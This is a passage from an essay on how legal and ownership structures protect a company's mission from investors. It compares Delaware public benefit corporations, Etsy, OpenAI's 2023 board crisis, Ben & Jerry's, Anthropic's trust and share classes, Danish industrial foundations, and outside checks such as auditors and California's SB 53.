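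In 2020 Delaware lowered the shareholder vote needed to become a PBC, or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a majority. The amendments also protect directors. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, and failing to strike the required balance does not count as bad faith unless the charter says otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets a company free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

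A company can also give up benefit corporation status quietly. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law, but had dropped the status by May 2024. The public learned of the change from CNBC more than a year later.

When the public benefit corporation (PBC) was a new legal form, many lawyers expected investors to avoid it. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) tested this in *The Future or Fancy?* with data on early investments in Delaware PBCs. Almost 300 of these companies had raised more than $2.5 billion by 2019, and their investors included ordinary venture capital firms, some of them among the best known. The investments were mostly small and early-stage.

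The title refers to two readings of this result. Investors may believe that a public purpose helps a business, or that the legal form will never cost them anything. The data can't separate the two, because few of these young companies had yet faced an expensive choice between purpose and profit. Firms can clearly raise money as PBCs, but that also makes PBC status weak evidence that a firm will sacrifice money for its purpose.

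### Etsy's retreat

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a private certificate instead of the legal status of a PBC. The nonprofit B Lab certified it in 2012 as a "B Corp", a company that meets B Lab's social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in 2015. To keep the certificate, it would eventually have had to become a PBC, which at the time required the votes of two-thirds of its shareholders.

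By early 2017 Etsy's growth had slowed and its costs were high. Black-and-White Capital, a fund with about 2% of the shares, publicly demanded changes, and larger investors were buying in. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson. Within two months Etsy had cut more than a fifth of its staff, and in November it announced that it would not become a PBC and would let its certification lapse. The following year it raised the commission it charged sellers from 3.5% to 5%.

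The changes worked commercially, and Etsy's shares rose several-fold over the next few years. Many sellers probably gained from a healthier marketplace too, so not everything Etsy did in 2017 betrayed them.

A fund with 2% of the votes could not remove anyone by itself, but it had influence because other shareholders might have voted with it. If Etsy had been a PBC, its directors would have had a better legal reason to refuse, but the same shareholders could still have replaced them. Protecting a purpose from investors therefore requires taking away some of their votes.

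### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

By 2023, OpenAI's investors could not vote, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board's six members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, explaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The dismissal took effect at once, but they then lost control of the company:

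1. They gave no details, so staff and investors had no evidence to set against Altman's popularity. Six months later, Toner said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.
2. They had no successor whom the staff would follow. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, soon supported Altman's return, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. News reports at the time said they had also approached Dario Amodei about taking over and merging the two labs, and that he declined.
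3. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI lab and was willing to hire their colleagues. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could continue similar work there.
4. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too.
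5. The three outsiders could keep legal control of an almost empty company or give in. Late on 21 November they agreed to Altman's return, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors controlled the company, but its most valuable asset was its staff, who could leave. If most employees had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building AI without any nonprofit in charge. The dismissal would probably have slowed development for a few months at most.

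Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The firing therefore did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A board that stopped one release for a clear reason might keep more of the company's staff. But OpenAI's directors knew too little about the company partly because they depended on Altman for information, and a board deciding whether a model is dangerous would depend on management even more.

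In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, to its board. According to Stokel-Walker, he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment could help because he can judge technical claims for himself, which few directors of any AI company can do.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its purpose with a contract. When Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, the two companies agreed that an independent board would look after the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever would make financial and operational decisions and appoint the chief executive. It chose only a minority of the board, and the other directors chose their own successors.

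The arrangement lasted two decades, but Unilever and Ben & Jerry's had never agreed on which decisions belonged to the mission and which were business. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales. Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale while the case went on, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza.

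In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already declared Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, unfit to serve after an audit of the brand's charitable foundation, which she disputed. That month, new rules limited the board's directors to nine years, making Mittal and two colleagues ineligible.

An owner that can decide who qualifies for an independent board can change its membership without changing the mission in the contract, even through rules that are common and often sensible, such as term limits. Ben & Jerry's board could go to court over a broken promise, but unlike OpenAI's directors, it could not dismiss the managers who broke it.

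### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives different powers to its trust, founders, investors and employees. The table is based on the company's October 2026 filing and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
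| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. General votes fill three, so the founders can choose those directors. The trust elects the other four, though one of its choices needs further approval, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

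Investors therefore have little formal power. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote its Class N shares on ordinary matters. A fund with 2% of the Class A shares also can't rally other investors, as Black-and-White Capital could at Etsy, because the founders would outvote them all.

The trust's majority can be fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors before the share sale. The trust appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, in April 2026, but its appointees held a majority for only a few weeks because Jay Kreps, another of its choices, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei broke ties as chief executive unless he had a conflict of interest.

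The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth position was vacant in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

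*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the share sale, they were entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If they objected, they would still have to act through the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

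In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the percentages. A critic argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that even if shareholders never used this power, it could frighten trustees into doing what shareholders wanted. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among the documents filed with the share sale.

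Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, so employees could protect the trust by refusing to help the founders weaken it. But if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and employees sided with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, employees could use a formal vote as well as threaten to leave. Employees who join a competitor lose their special voting stock, so they would have more formal influence in a crisis if they stayed.

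The founders' control ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the 50.1% share, so two could decide if only three were left. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date.

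Suppliers have no vote either, but Anthropic needs their chips and some of their money. Broadcom has agreed to provide up to $42 billion of credit for renting equipment, at 9% interest, rising to 13% on credit issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a slowdown that reduced sales could also reduce the money available. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

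For now, that pressure is probably weak. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale alongside it, on top of the $131 billion it already had. Only about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. It could risk annoying a lender for a while, but would have more trouble replacing a chip supplier.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects its purpose much better against investors than against its founders. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or blocking a decision, and no sign that it opposed the founders' strategy of moving Anthropic from staying near the frontier to leading it. The founders' votes protect the company from impatient shareholders as long as the founders stay careful, but if they become less careful, the trust would have to confront the people who created it and who probably have the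 staff's loyalty.

### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has been protecting companies from investors for much longer. There, a founder can permanently give controlling shares to an industrial foundation, which has no owners and whose board must follow a charter. A public authority supervises the board and can remove members who neglect their duties. The board needs official approval to change the charter.

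The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. The foundation still controls Carlsberg and still funds research. Until 2007, its charter required it to own at least 51% of the company's shares. That year, with the authorities' approval, the foundation lowered the minimum to 25%, provided it kept 51% of the votes, so that Carlsberg could issue new shares and buy other brewers.

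*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had more stable ownership than other firms, borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) found that listed companies with foundation owners did at least as well as others on shareholder returns, accounting profits and market value.

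These results are some evidence against the fear that managers will become lazy without profit-seeking owners. But founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, which may partly explain why these companies survive longer. Low debt also helps a brewery survive a bad year more than it would help an AI lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for chips.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. The study doesn't show that separation caused the higher profits, and it didn't measure how well companies kept to their purpose. Still, it is a reason to doubt an arrangement like OpenAI's, in which most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

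Novo Nordisk, the maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, shows how strong a foundation's control can be. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to replace the board's members. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board the following month. Unlike the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, the change was not reversed within days, but the dispute was less dramatic and no competitor offered to hire the whole staff.

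The foundation used its power mainly because Novo Nordisk was falling behind its American rival Eli Lilly. This fits the foundation's purposes under its charter, which are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to support science and humanitarian causes. The foundation had not stopped the company from charging American patients very high prices for insulin.

Lasting ownership preserves a company's purpose only if the charter states that purpose clearly and the board gives it priority. Carlsberg's founder, J.C. Jacobsen, wanted good beer and scientific research, and his foundation still provides both. It has no instruction to reduce drinking, which would conflict with selling beer. A foundation told to develop AI for humanity's benefit would have a much vaguer task. Its board could decide, as Anthropic's founders did, that humanity benefits when its own lab leads.

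| Structure | Who can act | What they know | Whom they can remove | Who can change the rules | What others can threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PBC | Directors, or shareholders who sue | Directors know what managers tell them, and shareholders know less | Shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers | The board and a majority of shareholders | Investors can vote out the board |
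| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Nonprofit directors | Too little, by Toner's account | The chief executive | The board itself | Staff can leave, and a partner can hire them |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Its directors, through the courts | What the owner shares | No managers | The contract's parties, but the owner imposed new terms | The owner controls the money |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, through the directors they choose | Some advance notice and outside reviews | A majority of directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Staff can leave, and suppliers can withhold some funding |
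| Danish foundation | Its board, under public supervision | Often a great deal, because some members run or ran the company | The company's directors | The board, with official approval | Competitors can take customers |

Of these structures, only the Danish foundation normally needs an outside authority's approval to change its rules. OpenAI's agreement with California comes closest among AI labs, but it requires notice rather than approval.

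### Promises, auditors and laws

Outsiders can also hold a company to its purpose, starting with its public promises. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, investors can sue if it misleads them about something important, including its safety practices. But this law applies only to deception, and a company that openly weakens a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, has not deceived anyone about its new policy.

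California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, which gives them a reason to publish less demanding ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI accused Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, one with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

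The fines are also small for such large companies, and the publicity would probably hurt them more. A violation of SB 53 carries a fine of up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Auditors can find out what a company has not disclosed, but they are less reliable when the company chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment testing a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some factories instead received a randomly chosen auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of these auditors' readings.

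Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the experiment were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could similarly assign evaluators to labs and pay them from a common fund, though an assessment of a model's intentions would be harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney emissions.

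Employees often know about problems before any auditor does. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or appropriate people inside the company. The list doesn't include independent evaluators such as METR. If the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had shared safety concerns only with METR, this part of the law might not have protected them. Adding approved evaluators to the list would close the gap.

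All these measures help outsiders check whether a company keeps its commitments, but they don't make those commitments less expensive to keep when rivals have made none. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $300 million a year to run, plus $3 billion in lost profit as customers move to less strict competitors. The directors of a PBC could reasonably refuse to give up $3.3 billion. Even trustees who care only about safety might worry that the lab would lose its influence along with its customers. If a law required every competitor to have the same safeguard, the cost would fall to roughly $300 million.

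A charter can put more careful people in charge of that decision, but only a market-wide rule can remove the $3 billion. Gan calls this pressure business stealing, and in Gan's model it accounts for most of the difference between racing labs and labs under a common rule.

For example, in March 2023 Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi all announced cuts of at least 70% to the US list prices of some of their insulins. Politicians had criticised those prices for years, but from January 2024 a change in Medicaid's rules would make it very expensive to keep them. A foundation with a humanitarian purpose controls Novo Nordisk, and the other two companies have ordinary shareholders, yet all three acted within about two weeks.

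A common rule can also be too weak, and companies will lobby to keep it that way. A firm with a sincere purpose could help by supporting a strict rule even where it would lose money. The rule also protects a firm only from competitors that must follow it too, so Chinese labs outside an American law could still take customers from American ones. The American lead over them leaves room for only a short delay.
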